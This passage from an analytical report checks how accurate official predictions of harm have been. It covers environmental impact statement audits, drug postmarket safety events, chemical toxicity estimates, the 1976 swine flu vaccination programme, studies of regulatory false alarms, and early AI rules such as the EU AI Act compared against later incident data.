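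None of the six feared harms has occurred, so the hit rate is zero, and it would still be zero if the two nanotube diseases were counted as one fear. Five of the six are unresolved, and Hansen and Tickner had a formal category for such cases, "the jury is still out". Coverage is also zero because these rules did not name the only confirmed illness, the chemist's nickel allergy, but one patient is too few for that figure to mean much.

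## How accurate are official predictions when hundreds are checked at once?

The rules for the six technologies named 29 feared harms, too few to show how well officials predict in general. But governments also rely on predictions whenever they approve a road, a drug or a new chemical, and researchers have later checked hundreds of these predictions at a time. The harms involved are far more familiar than those of nanotubes, and the data are usually better. If these predictions are often wrong, forecasts about a new technology will probably be no more accurate.

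### Auditing an environmental impact statement

An environmental impact statement predicts what a large project, such as a motorway or a power station, will do to its surroundings. The United States began requiring these statements in 1969, and many countries now do the same, according to *Lessons from an International Initiative to Set and Share Good Practice*. In the European Union, the developer seeking permission to build prepares the report, and so has a reason to understate the harm.

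An auditor goes back to the statement years later, lists its predictions and looks for records of what happened. If the statement predicts that noise at the nearest house will stay below 55 decibels, and the council has measured the noise, the auditor can compare the measurement with the prediction. A prediction that the project "may cause some disturbance to wildlife" is hard to check because almost any outcome would fit it.

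Official practice largely neglects this kind of checking. Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues note in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* that academics have done many audits for research, each with a different method.

A 1987 American audit checked 239 forecasts from a representative set of 29 environmental impact statements. Only 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and the audit found even fewer unanticipated impacts.

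A 1991 Australian audit, the first to cover a whole country, included only numerical predictions that monitoring data could test. Their average accuracy was 44%. Accuracy averaged 33% for impacts that turned out worse than predicted and 53% for those that were as predicted or milder. If accuracy means the smaller figure divided by the larger, a forecast scores 33% when the real impact is three times as large as predicted. The comparison slightly favors the second group, because that group includes every forecast that was exactly right.

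The British results look much better. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 that could be tested, 383 (79%) were judged accurate or nearly accurate. The other 377 were untestable, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or the timing of the impact. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reported similar preliminary results from eight British projects, where 78% of the predictions were in words rather than numbers.

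The 79% covers only the testable predictions. The auditors confirmed that 383 of all 865 predictions, or 44%, were about right. If every untestable prediction was also right, the share would be 88%.

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the difference between 30%, 44% and 79% could come from how the auditors scored the predictions. Suppose a quarry's impact statement makes ten predictions.

- Three are numbers. One proves exact, and in the other two the real impact is three times the forecast.
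- Three are in words but specific, such as "blasting will not crack any houses". All three come true.
- Two are too vague to fail.
- Two concern things that nobody measured.

| Scoring method | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count only clear successes, out of all ten | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Count the vague predictions as successes too | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Drop everything vague or unmeasured | 4 of 6 | 67% |
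| Average the closeness of the numbers | (100% + 33% + 33%) / 3 | 56% |

The American figure of 30% resembles the top row, the British figure the third and the Australian figure the last, though the quarry's forecasts are the same in every row. The British audit also gave credit for being "nearly accurate" and accepted predictions made in words, which are easier to meet than numerical ones. Real differences between the countries may also explain some of the gap, but the published percentages cannot show how much.

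Vagueness distorts these scores the most because vague predictions can be counted as successes. An auditor who asked only whether each American forecast was consistent with events would have passed nearly 60% of them, but almost half of those would have passed only because they were vague. People who write impact statements also have good reasons to be vague. A developer can defend a prediction of "minor" effects on a stream more easily than a prediction of a 5% drop in its flow, which measurements could disprove. The best protection is for auditors to decide, before looking at the outcome, what result would count against each prediction, and to leave out any prediction for which there is no such result.

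The audits agree that the statements rarely missed a type of impact altogether. The British audit found six unpredicted impacts in 28 projects, or about one for every five projects. Auditors who start from a list of predictions may overlook impacts that are not on it, but even if they missed half, the total would be only 12.

### Newer audits of mines and a power station

Recent audits have mostly examined the benefits that developers promise. Those benefits matter because officials often approve a project after judging that they outweigh the damage. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, checked three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia, Canada. The mines delivered 59% of the jobs and 34% of the corporate tax revenue forecast in their assessments.

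*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) extended the exercise to 27 mines that the province had approved and that should have opened between 1995 and 2022. Only seven opened on time, and 13 have never operated. Regulation was cited as a factor in only three of the 20 delayed projects, although mining companies often blame it for such delays. Where data existed, production was 77% below forecast, employment 82% and tax revenue 100%.

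Those last figures probably exaggerate the error. The audit gave a delayed mine a score of zero for each year it was late, and it stopped counting at the predicted closing date even if the mine kept operating. A mine that opened five years late and then delivered everything its owners promised would therefore look like a partial failure. The audit also left out many mines that had too little public data. Even so, a government that approved a delayed mine for jobs in 2010 did not get them that year.

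The most worrying evidence on predictions of harm comes from American hardrock mines, which mostly produce metals. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues reviewed the impact statements of 70 large mines and compared the predictions with actual water quality at 24 of them. Earthworks, a campaign group, summarises the research in *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines* and reports that problems were worse than predicted at the vast majority of mines. It blames regulators, companies and consultants for not comparing predictions with results, so modellers never corrected methods that had failed. Earthworks has an interest in making mines look bad, but its explanation fits the wider neglect of follow-up.

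An audit of the early construction years at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, found that forecasts of the workforce, road traffic and pressure on health services were mostly close. Predictions of where workers would live were less accurate, because far more than expected rented privately in one town. Nobody had predicted that some workers would annoy nearby villages by parking there. The auditors found too little public monitoring data to judge the predictions about the natural environment. The errors involved people's choices, as Parson's view of familiar and behavioural harms would lead us to expect.

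### What drug trials miss

Before a new drug goes on sale in the United States, its maker must satisfy the FDA that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence is far better than any available for drones or gene splicing, because researchers have tested the drug on people. But most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. By the statistical rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect up to 3 in every 1,000, or 3,000 people if a million take the drug. Trials this short also cannot reveal harm that takes years to develop.

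In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and public safety communications. They found 123 of these events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). The first event typically came about four years after approval.

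Only three drugs were withdrawn. The FDA's judgment that a drug was worth selling therefore held up in nearly every case, although the agency did not know all the risks for nearly a third of the drugs. It could miss some risks and still be right to approve a drug, because it only had to get the balance of benefit and risk right, and most of the new risks could be handled with a warning.

Safety events were more common among drugs for psychiatric illness, drugs approved through a faster route for serious diseases, and drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so speed alone does not seem to be the problem. The quickest reviews may have gone to drugs with the clearest evidence, while approvals near a deadline may include difficult cases that officials had to decide before they were ready.

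A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), looked at 52 cancer drugs that went through the faster route from 2011 to 2020. At most 12 of them (23%) later had a boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal. That is lower than the earlier 32%, though these drugs have had less time for safety problems to appear. The study's own figure is much higher, at 36 drugs (69%), because it also counts ordinary additions to the list of warnings on the label, which the 2017 study left out.

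Mooghali and colleagues also found that 12 of 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer scrutiny may have uncovered more problems, or the FDA may have demanded the analyses where it already expected them. Either way, a drug with no later warning may still have caused harm.

Drugs also keep gaining new warnings for decades. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study that estimated a 20% chance that a drug would gain a boxed warning or leave the market over 25 years, with half of the new boxed warnings appearing within seven years. A regulator who judged those forecasts after five years would have overestimated their accuracy.

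### Predicting poison from a molecule's shape

Chemicals are a cleaner test because laboratories can check each prediction directly. Companies did not have to test a new chemical before notifying EPA, and more than half of the notices contained no test data. EPA's experts therefore estimated a chemical's toxicity from its structure, mostly by comparing it with similar molecules whose effects were known. The European Community required a basic set of laboratory tests before a company could sell a new chemical.

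In a joint project with the European Commission, EPA (1993) applied the American method to 144 chemicals that companies had already tested for Europe. The method did well on some questions. In 93% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a chemical would break down easily, and for 82% of the chemicals compared, its estimate of the dose that kills fish was correct to within a factor of ten.

The predictions were less accurate for damage from repeated doses. They gave the right level of concern for 57% of the chemicals, too low a level for 29% and too high for 13%. Many of the errors were small, but Europe had officially classified eight of the chemicals as dangerous on repeated exposure, and for six of those the prediction was at least one level too low.

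The results for immediate effects look respectable overall but worse when we separate the dangerous chemicals from the harmless ones. The table uses the counts in the EPA report and adds the score a forecaster would get by calling every chemical harmless.

| Harm | Agreement with tests | Score of the lazy forecaster | Dangerous chemicals the method caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by a single swallowed dose | 85% | 85% | 3 of 21 |
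| Skin irritation | 82% | 85% | 14 of 22 |
| Eye irritation | 78% | 73% | 26 of 39 |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 80% | 9 of 28 |

As with Finley's tornado forecasts, a high accuracy score can be misleading here. Most new chemicals are not very poisonous, so a method can score 85% while missing 18 of the 21 that are. For skin irritation, the method was less accurate than always predicting no irritation, but it was much more useful because it caught most of the irritants. However, EPA's reviewers did not normally predict these immediate effects. They concentrated on long-term harm, where missing a danger would matter more.

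Experts also disagreed about which predictions were mistaken, because even a laboratory result may not settle whether a warning was false. European experts concluded that EPA had correctly judged whether a chemical causes genetic mutations in 87% of cases. EPA put the figure at 94%, because it thought 12 of its apparent false alarms were real dangers that the European tests were too insensitive to detect. EPA may have been right, since similar chemicals had caused mutations in other tests, but nobody had run those tests on the 12.

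The tests also had a larger gap. EPA's experts suspected that 66 of the 144 chemicals could cause harms that the basic European tests did not cover, such as cancer or damage to an unborn child. The EPA report's European authors called this "a considerable source of disquiet". They could not tell whether the suspicions were correct.

The Europeans concluded that structural prediction might stand in for some tests, such as those on fish, but not for tests of irritation or allergy. They also pointed out that the Community's 12 national authorities could not easily copy the method, because it depended on a skilled team that had worked together for years at one agency. These figures describe the methods of 1993, and chemists have since built many computer models to make such predictions. EU law now accepts predictions of this kind in place of standard tests if they meet certain conditions, according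 to *How to use and report (Q)SARs*, a guide from the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA.

### What carries over to new technologies

Impact statements rarely missed a type of harm because their writers knew from earlier roads and quarries what to look for. Rule-makers facing a new technology have no such list, and their coverage ranged from zero to 57% across the six technologies. The completeness of impact statements is therefore a poor guide to how complete a first list of feared harms will be.

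Errors about the size of a harm are more likely to carry over to new technologies. Forecasters were often wrong by a large factor even when they had data from similar mines and were predicting ordinary quantities such as jobs. Forecasters with no comparable cases have even less evidence to work from. In 2016, the economists Dourado and Hammond underestimated the rate of damaging drone collisions by a factor of 30 or more.

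Most advance rules avoided this kind of error because they gave no numbers. The FAA feared that drones would hit aircraft, and that prediction counts as correct because there were three damaging strikes, but it would also have counted as correct after one strike or a hundred. An Australian auditor would have excluded it as untestable. The perfect hit rates for the internet and drone rules therefore rest on a more lenient test than the audit results, and they do not prove that officials predict the effects of new technologies better than developers predict the effects of quarries.

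Regulators' forecasts may not err in the same direction as developers' forecasts, because the two groups have different incentives. A mining company seeking a permit gains from promising many jobs and little pollution, while an agency justifying a new rule gains from describing a serious danger. Audits of developers' forecasts cannot show whether regulators overstate harms.

Missing records are a problem in both settings. Of the 29 feared harms, 12 (41%) remain unresolved, close to the 44% of British predictions that auditors could not test. The match is partly a coincidence, since some of the 12 concern diseases that take decades to appear. But others are unresolved because nobody collected the data, as with many of the British predictions. Few researchers have measured nanotubes in rivers, and no agency can count the job applicants whom employers quietly rejected because of their genes.

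## Do regulators raise false alarms more often than they miss real harms?

Critics of early regulation often say that the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a plausible danger before anyone has proved it, produces rules against dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They examined 88 of the critics' alleged cases of over-regulation and accepted only four as genuine. Hansen and Tickner updated the study in 2013 for the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

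### How 88 alleged false alarms became four

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books, including a 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health.

They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later science showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The term "high confidence" comes from the UN's climate panel, which uses it for 67% to 95% certainty. To judge each case, they looked first at reviews by international expert bodies, then national reviews, then journal articles. If the reviews disagreed, they usually did not accept the case as a false positive.

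They sorted the 88 cases into six categories. The numbers come from counting the entries in their published list.

| Category | Cases | Why a case belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard existed and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but the authorities did not act | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
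| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power, where critics left out radioactive waste |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common.

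- **Maize blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a disease that had devastated the previous crop to return. The disease did return, but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.
- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people.
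- **Food irradiation.** In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Other approvals stopped until the 1980s, although reviews by then had found the food safe to eat.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.

Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved limits on a product. The other two were government programmes, so they provide little evidence about whether officials restrict new technologies too readily.

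### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Early in 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Sencer and Millar (2006), two insiders from the Center for Disease Control (CDC), report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to it, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. The two most recent epidemics, in 1957 and 1968, had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, and both times vaccination had come too late to prevent most infections.

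Officials had little time to decide because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to fertilise more. At a meeting on 10 March, most of the CDC's advisers wanted to vaccinate everyone, but one suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. David Sencer, the CDC's director, thought distributing it at that point would take too long. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme and asked Congress for $135 million.

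There was already some reason for doubt. Searches around Fort Dix had found no cases outside the base. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. The programme's scientists knew of the British results but went ahead. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. Sencer and Millar think this convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

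The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC had 107 reports, including six deaths. The rate was about one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 45 million people would have 225 to 450 cases with the vaccine and fewer than 45 without it. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

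History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* reports that more than 30 of several hundred patients died, while *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives 25 deaths. The rates suggest that the vaccine caused most of the cases, though a few of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation. In February 1977 the new health secretary dismissed Sencer. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the episode caused a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

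Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated, so the predicted epidemic was a false alarm and not a harm the vaccine prevented.

Sencer and Millar still defend the decision, writing that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". Sencer was defending his own record, but a rough calculation supports him. Suppose an epidemic like the one in 1968 would have killed 33,000 Americans, vaccinating in advance would have prevented half of those deaths, and a stockpile would have prevented a quarter. Vaccinating early then saves 8,250 more lives than the stockpile if the epidemic comes, but causes about 30 deaths whether it comes or not. It is the better choice if the chance of an epidemic is above roughly 0.4%, and experts in March 1976 thought the chance was much higher.

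The result depends on how much worse a stockpile would have been than immediate vaccination. If officials could have distributed the stockpile fast enough that an epidemic would have killed only 500 more people, the chance of an epidemic would have had to be above 6% to justify vaccinating immediately. A chance that high is much harder to believe after months without a case outside Fort Dix. Hansen and Tickner found that participants in the March meeting never properly discussed the stockpile, which seems a more serious failing than the wrong forecast.

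### Could the study have hidden more false alarms?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of measuring false alarms but argued that the study's criteria could classify even non-existent risks as "real". According to Cox, the researchers sometimes treated each of the following as evidence of a real risk:

- a company had contaminated its own product;
- nobody knew a safe level of exposure;
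- regulators had assumed the worst plausible value, which the researchers took as the true one;
- children might swallow contaminated soil, which the researchers took as evidence that fears about dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were justified;
- a survey had found a statistical association, which the researchers took as proof of cause.

If Cox is right, the study may have found few false positives because of how it defined the alternatives.

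Hansen and Tickner replied in 2013 that judging the evidence is partly subjective and that other researchers might classify a few cases differently. They said they had made their method transparent so that others could repeat it, and that with 88 cases they were confident in the main result. Their reply reasonably answers the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't address Cox's complaint that the criteria are biased in one direction. The published list labels each case and refers readers to Hansen's master's thesis for the reasons.

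Some of the labels do look doubtful. The risks labelled real include asbestos in schools and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, but also monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that US regulators consider safe. Even a risk correctly labelled real may have been exaggerated. Critics had called acid rain harmless to American forests, and the official assessment of 1996 found damage in some highly sensitive forests, such as high-altitude spruce and fir, but not in most others. That finding contradicted the critics, but it also showed that fears for forests in general were mostly wrong. A National Academies report similarly notes that risk decisions are seldom a simple choice between dangerous and safe.

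### Recounting the 88 cases

The figure of four out of 88, or 5%, is misleading because it treats undecided cases as if they were not false alarms. A fairer count leaves out the 32 undecided cases, the 11 alarms on which regulators never acted, and the 13 cases that depended on a narrow definition of risk or a trade-off between risks. The evidence has settled the other 32 cases, 28 as real and four as false. Assuming that all the undecided cases will prove false gives an upper bound on the share of false alarms.

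| Way of counting | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alleged cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Settled cases only | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Settled and undecided cases, if half the undecided ones prove false | 20 | 64 | 31% |
| Settled and undecided cases, if all the undecided ones prove false | 36 | 64 | 56% |

The scenario in the last row is very unlikely. The undecided cases include BSE, or "mad cow disease", whose human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. But they also include fears that night lights cause leukaemia and that electric blankets are dangerous. Harm to monarch butterflies is listed as undecided too, although the 2001 field studies are strong evidence against it. The truth is probably somewhere in the middle of the table, but the study doesn't let us tell where.

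Accepting part of Cox's objection changes the numbers less than one might expect. If half of the 28 cases classed as real risks were undecided, false alarms would make up four of the 18 settled cases, or 22%. The upper bound on the share of false alarms would rise to 50 out of 64, or 78%, so the study could then rule out little.

The seven cases with "too narrow a definition of risk" could also raise the number of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner judged each activity as a whole, so a fear about one type of cancer did not count as a false alarm if the product caused another. If each harm were scored separately and the critics were right about all seven, there would be 11 false alarms among 39 settled cases, or 28%.

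### Why neither list gives a base rate

Even a perfect classification of the 88 cases would not show how often regulators raise false alarms, because critics chose the cases. They complained about high-profile rules that they thought were unnecessary, and many of those turned out to be justified. The list leaves out rules that nobody attacked, some of which were useless and some of which worked.

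The *Late lessons* reports have the opposite bias, since most of their case studies are missed harms. Someone could find enough cases to fill such a book even if regulators missed harms only occasionally.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but their study did not count false negatives, so it cannot support the comparison. It better supports the claim that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since at least 28 of the 88 entries, nearly a third, seem to have been real dangers.

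Grandjean's *Science for precautionary decision-making* reports that nearly all exposure limits for hazardous substances have fallen over time, as researchers found harm at lower levels. This suggests that the first limits were usually too lenient. The trend is better evidence than a set of chosen disasters because it covers a whole class of rules, although limits may also fall because people become richer and demand more safety. These substances were already known to be dangerous, so the trend is evidence about how well officials judged the size of harms, not about whether they feared the right ones.

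Missed harms may also go uncounted because nobody studies the substances that cause them. Grandjean found that lead appeared in 8,926 articles in environmental journals from 2000 to 2009. In the same period, 13 widely produced chemicals that EPA had listed as needing more research appeared 352 times altogether, and five did not appear at all.

The balance between false alarms and missed harms also depends on how common real dangers are. *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner, 2023), a talk at Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, compares regulatory errors with the errors of medical tests. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 suspect products, restricts 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly restricts 10% of the safe ones. It would raise more false alarms than it missed harms unless more than a third of the products were dangerous.

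| Dangerous products | Harms missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 10 | 95 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The regulator is equally skilled in both rows, but false alarms outnumber missed harms by more than nine to one in the first and are half as common as missed harms in the second. So a simple count of errors is a poor measure of a regulator's judgment.

The same example weakens the claim that regulators can safely be more cautious because they have raised few false alarms in the past. Hansen and Tickner themselves think that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false positives, and that American rule-making has become slow and burdensome since the 1970s. If so, the few false alarms in the record come from officials who waited for strong evidence. In the first row, a more cautious regulator might restrict 95% of the dangerous products and 30% of the safe ones. It would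 miss two or three harms but raise 285 false alarms. That could still be the better policy if the additional harms it prevented were serious enough, but the record of reluctant regulators would not have predicted the increase in false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner also argue that false positives do less damage because authorities can correct them quickly. The swine flu programme did end within a year, but the FDA took about 15 years to start approving new uses of irradiation again. Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms can encourage innovation, as the saccharin warning helped rival sweeteners. This argument leaves out what people lost because of the alarm, and any restriction on one product will help its competitors.

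### Can anyone recognise a true warning early?

Mazur's 31 technology controversies avoid some of the selection problem because Mazur did not choose them. Thirteen of the warnings (42%) proved false, over three times the share among the settled cases in the list of 88. The gap arises partly because Mazur counted alarms whether or not regulators acted, and sorted every case as valid or not. The two studies also judged some of the same cases differently. The list of 88 cites Mazur's book for seven entries, but Hansen and Tickner accepted none of them as false positives. One is the 1959 cranberry scare over a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer, which Resources lists as a false alarm and Hansen and Tickner list as undecided.

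Mazur asked whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. According to Resources, two features helped distinguish them.

- **The source.** Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group.
- **The timing.** Warnings were more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares.

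The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference, even when journalists or campaigners had worked hard to increase it. Heavy promotion is therefore not a sign that a warning is either important or invented.

Both features have a famous exception in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about the pesticide DDT. Carson was a writer, not a scientist at a research institution, and her warning came soon after the alarms over cranberries and over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. The features therefore change the odds but don't settle any particular case.

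A bigger problem is that Mazur found the features in the same 31 cases he used to support them. If a researcher checks five features unrelated to whether a warning is true, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will seem to matter at the usual 5% significance level. Only a new set of warnings can show whether a feature helps identify true ones, and nobody appears to have tried this. *Warnings*, a 2017 book on the same question, does not provide such a test. According to a review from NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, the book concentrates on scientists from prestigious institutions, so it cannot show whether their warnings are true more often than other people's.

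The technologies covered earlier give mixed results on the first feature. The swine flu alarm came from government officials and was false, as Mazur's rule would suggest. But leading biologists raised the alarm about gene splicing, and the warning about monarch butterflies came from a paper in *Nature*. Neither danger turned out to be serious. A few hand-picked cases cannot refute the rule, but they suggest that a respectable source is weak evidence that a warning is true when the research is new and nobody has yet measured exposure.

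## How well have the first AI rules predicted the harms of AI?

Lawmakers began writing advance rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in about 2019, and AI companies followed in 2023. The rules are so recent that any judgment of their accuracy is provisional, and some of them do not apply yet. But there is already enough evidence to compare three sets of rules with what has happened: the European Union's AI Act, the Texas and California laws on election deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI), and the safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves.

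### What the EU expected in 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it promised to intervene only where there was already cause for concern or where concern could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future".

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned four uses: manipulating people in ways they cannot consciously notice, exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people, scoring citizens' general trustworthiness, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also named eight high-risk areas, where developers would have to use good data, keep records and allow human oversight. Chatbots would have to tell users that they were machines, and people who published deepfakes would have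 to label them.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's risk levels as the result of an abstract assessment by EU lawmakers, who judged how dangerous each use would be and did not count incidents.

Large-scale harm had already occurred in two of the high-risk areas, essential services and education. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after its tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In 2020 a grading algorithm in England set almost 40% of A-level results below teachers' predictions. The rules for these areas were reactions to past harm, so the score leaves them out. The other eleven fears compare with later events as follows.

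| Feared harm | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden techniques manipulate people into harming themselves or others | Unresolved | Incident reports rarely reveal whether anyone designed a system to do this |
| Systems exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people | Unresolved | As for hidden techniques |
| Public authorities score citizens' general trustworthiness | Unresolved | Amnesty International argued in 2024 that a Danish welfare fraud system might amount to this |
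| Live facial recognition infringes people's rights in public places | Hit | London police stopped an anti-knife-crime volunteer after a false match in 2024 |
| Other biometric systems identify the wrong person | Hit | Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant for a carjacking she did not commit |
| AI failures disrupt power, water or traffic | Unresolved | The hazard is plausible, but infrastructure is not among the commonest areas for incidents |
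| Hiring software discriminates | Hit | A tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software rejected older applicants |
| Police rely on faulty risk assessments | Hit | Spanish police rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low weeks before her husband killed her in 2022 |
| Migration systems treat people unfairly | Hit | An American app for asylum seekers often failed to recognise dark-skinned faces |
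| AI introduces errors into court decisions | Hit | Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after their staff had used AI tools |
| Chatbots and deepfakes deceive people | Hit | Fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfaked video call |

Seven of the eleven feared harms (64%) occurred. Some were easy to forecast. By April 2021, American police had already arrested at least three men because of false facial recognition matches, and Spanish police had been using their risk algorithm since 2007.

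### Incidents sorted by the Act's categories

Several organisations collect news reports of harm from AI, and researchers have sorted the reported incidents by the EU AI Act's categories. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD recorded between January 2024 and May 2025.

| Type of incident | Approximate share |
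|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered well enough by other EU law, such as copyright disputes | Almost half |
| Covered by the Act's bans, or similar enough to consider banning | 20% |
| In one of the eight high-risk areas | 10% |
| Involving regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | 10% |
| Deepfakes without labels, or risks that had not yet caused harm | The rest |

The 20% includes many incidents that the bans did not clearly cover, mainly sexual deepfakes and fraud, so it does not measure how well the Commission chose its bans in 2021.

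The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* sorts incidents from a different collection, the AI Incident Database, and puts 5% in the Act's banned category and 26% in its high-risk category. The Commission's equivalent high-risk figure is about 20% once you include the many regulated products that the Act also treats as high-risk.

These percentages are unstable. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gave 3% and 35%. A language model assigns the categories, and the researchers who run the tracker warn that it sometimes disagrees with experts. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could assign the Act's four risk levels to incidents that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts only 54% of the time.

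The causes of the incidents are easier to establish than their legal categories. About half the incidents in the MIT tracker were intentional, and malicious actors caused more than any other source of risk. Most of the malicious cases involved fraud and scams. Zhang and colleagues grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents, and fraud and scams were the most common types.

| Type of harm | Share of incidents |
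|---|---|
| Systems that were not capable or reliable enough | 20% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 11% |
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | 9% |
| Loss of privacy | 6% |

Discrimination, a central worry in 2021, is not among the six. Its absence is weak evidence that it is rare, because journalists can spot a fake video of a celebrity more easily than a program that quietly rejects job applicants. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limits of such databases. Genetic discrimination was hard to count for the same reason.

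The EU's high-risk rules cover only part of the reported harm. Lawmakers mostly imagined organisations such as banks or police forces using AI carelessly, but much of the reported harm comes from people who deliberately use it to cheat or humiliate others. American aviation officials made a similar mistake when they wrote their drone rules for operators who might make errors and overlooked smugglers.

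*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), a study of the Act's monitoring duties, has the same gap because it left out malicious misuse and misinformation, which removed about half of the incidents first selected. In 77% of the remaining 480 incidents, the study found no sign of the monitoring that the Act requires, and outsiders such as journalists and users had discovered 95% of the problems. But the monitoring duties did not yet apply, and a database of public reports contains few problems that companies found and fixed themselves. The study is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose than of how little they monitor.

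### General-purpose models and "nudification" apps

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so a program that ranked job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This works badly for a general-purpose model, which can rank applicants, write malware or talk to a lonely teenager, whatever its developer intended. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) said that most AI systems at the time still followed rules written by programmers. That was probably true, but ten months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already do many kinds of writing.

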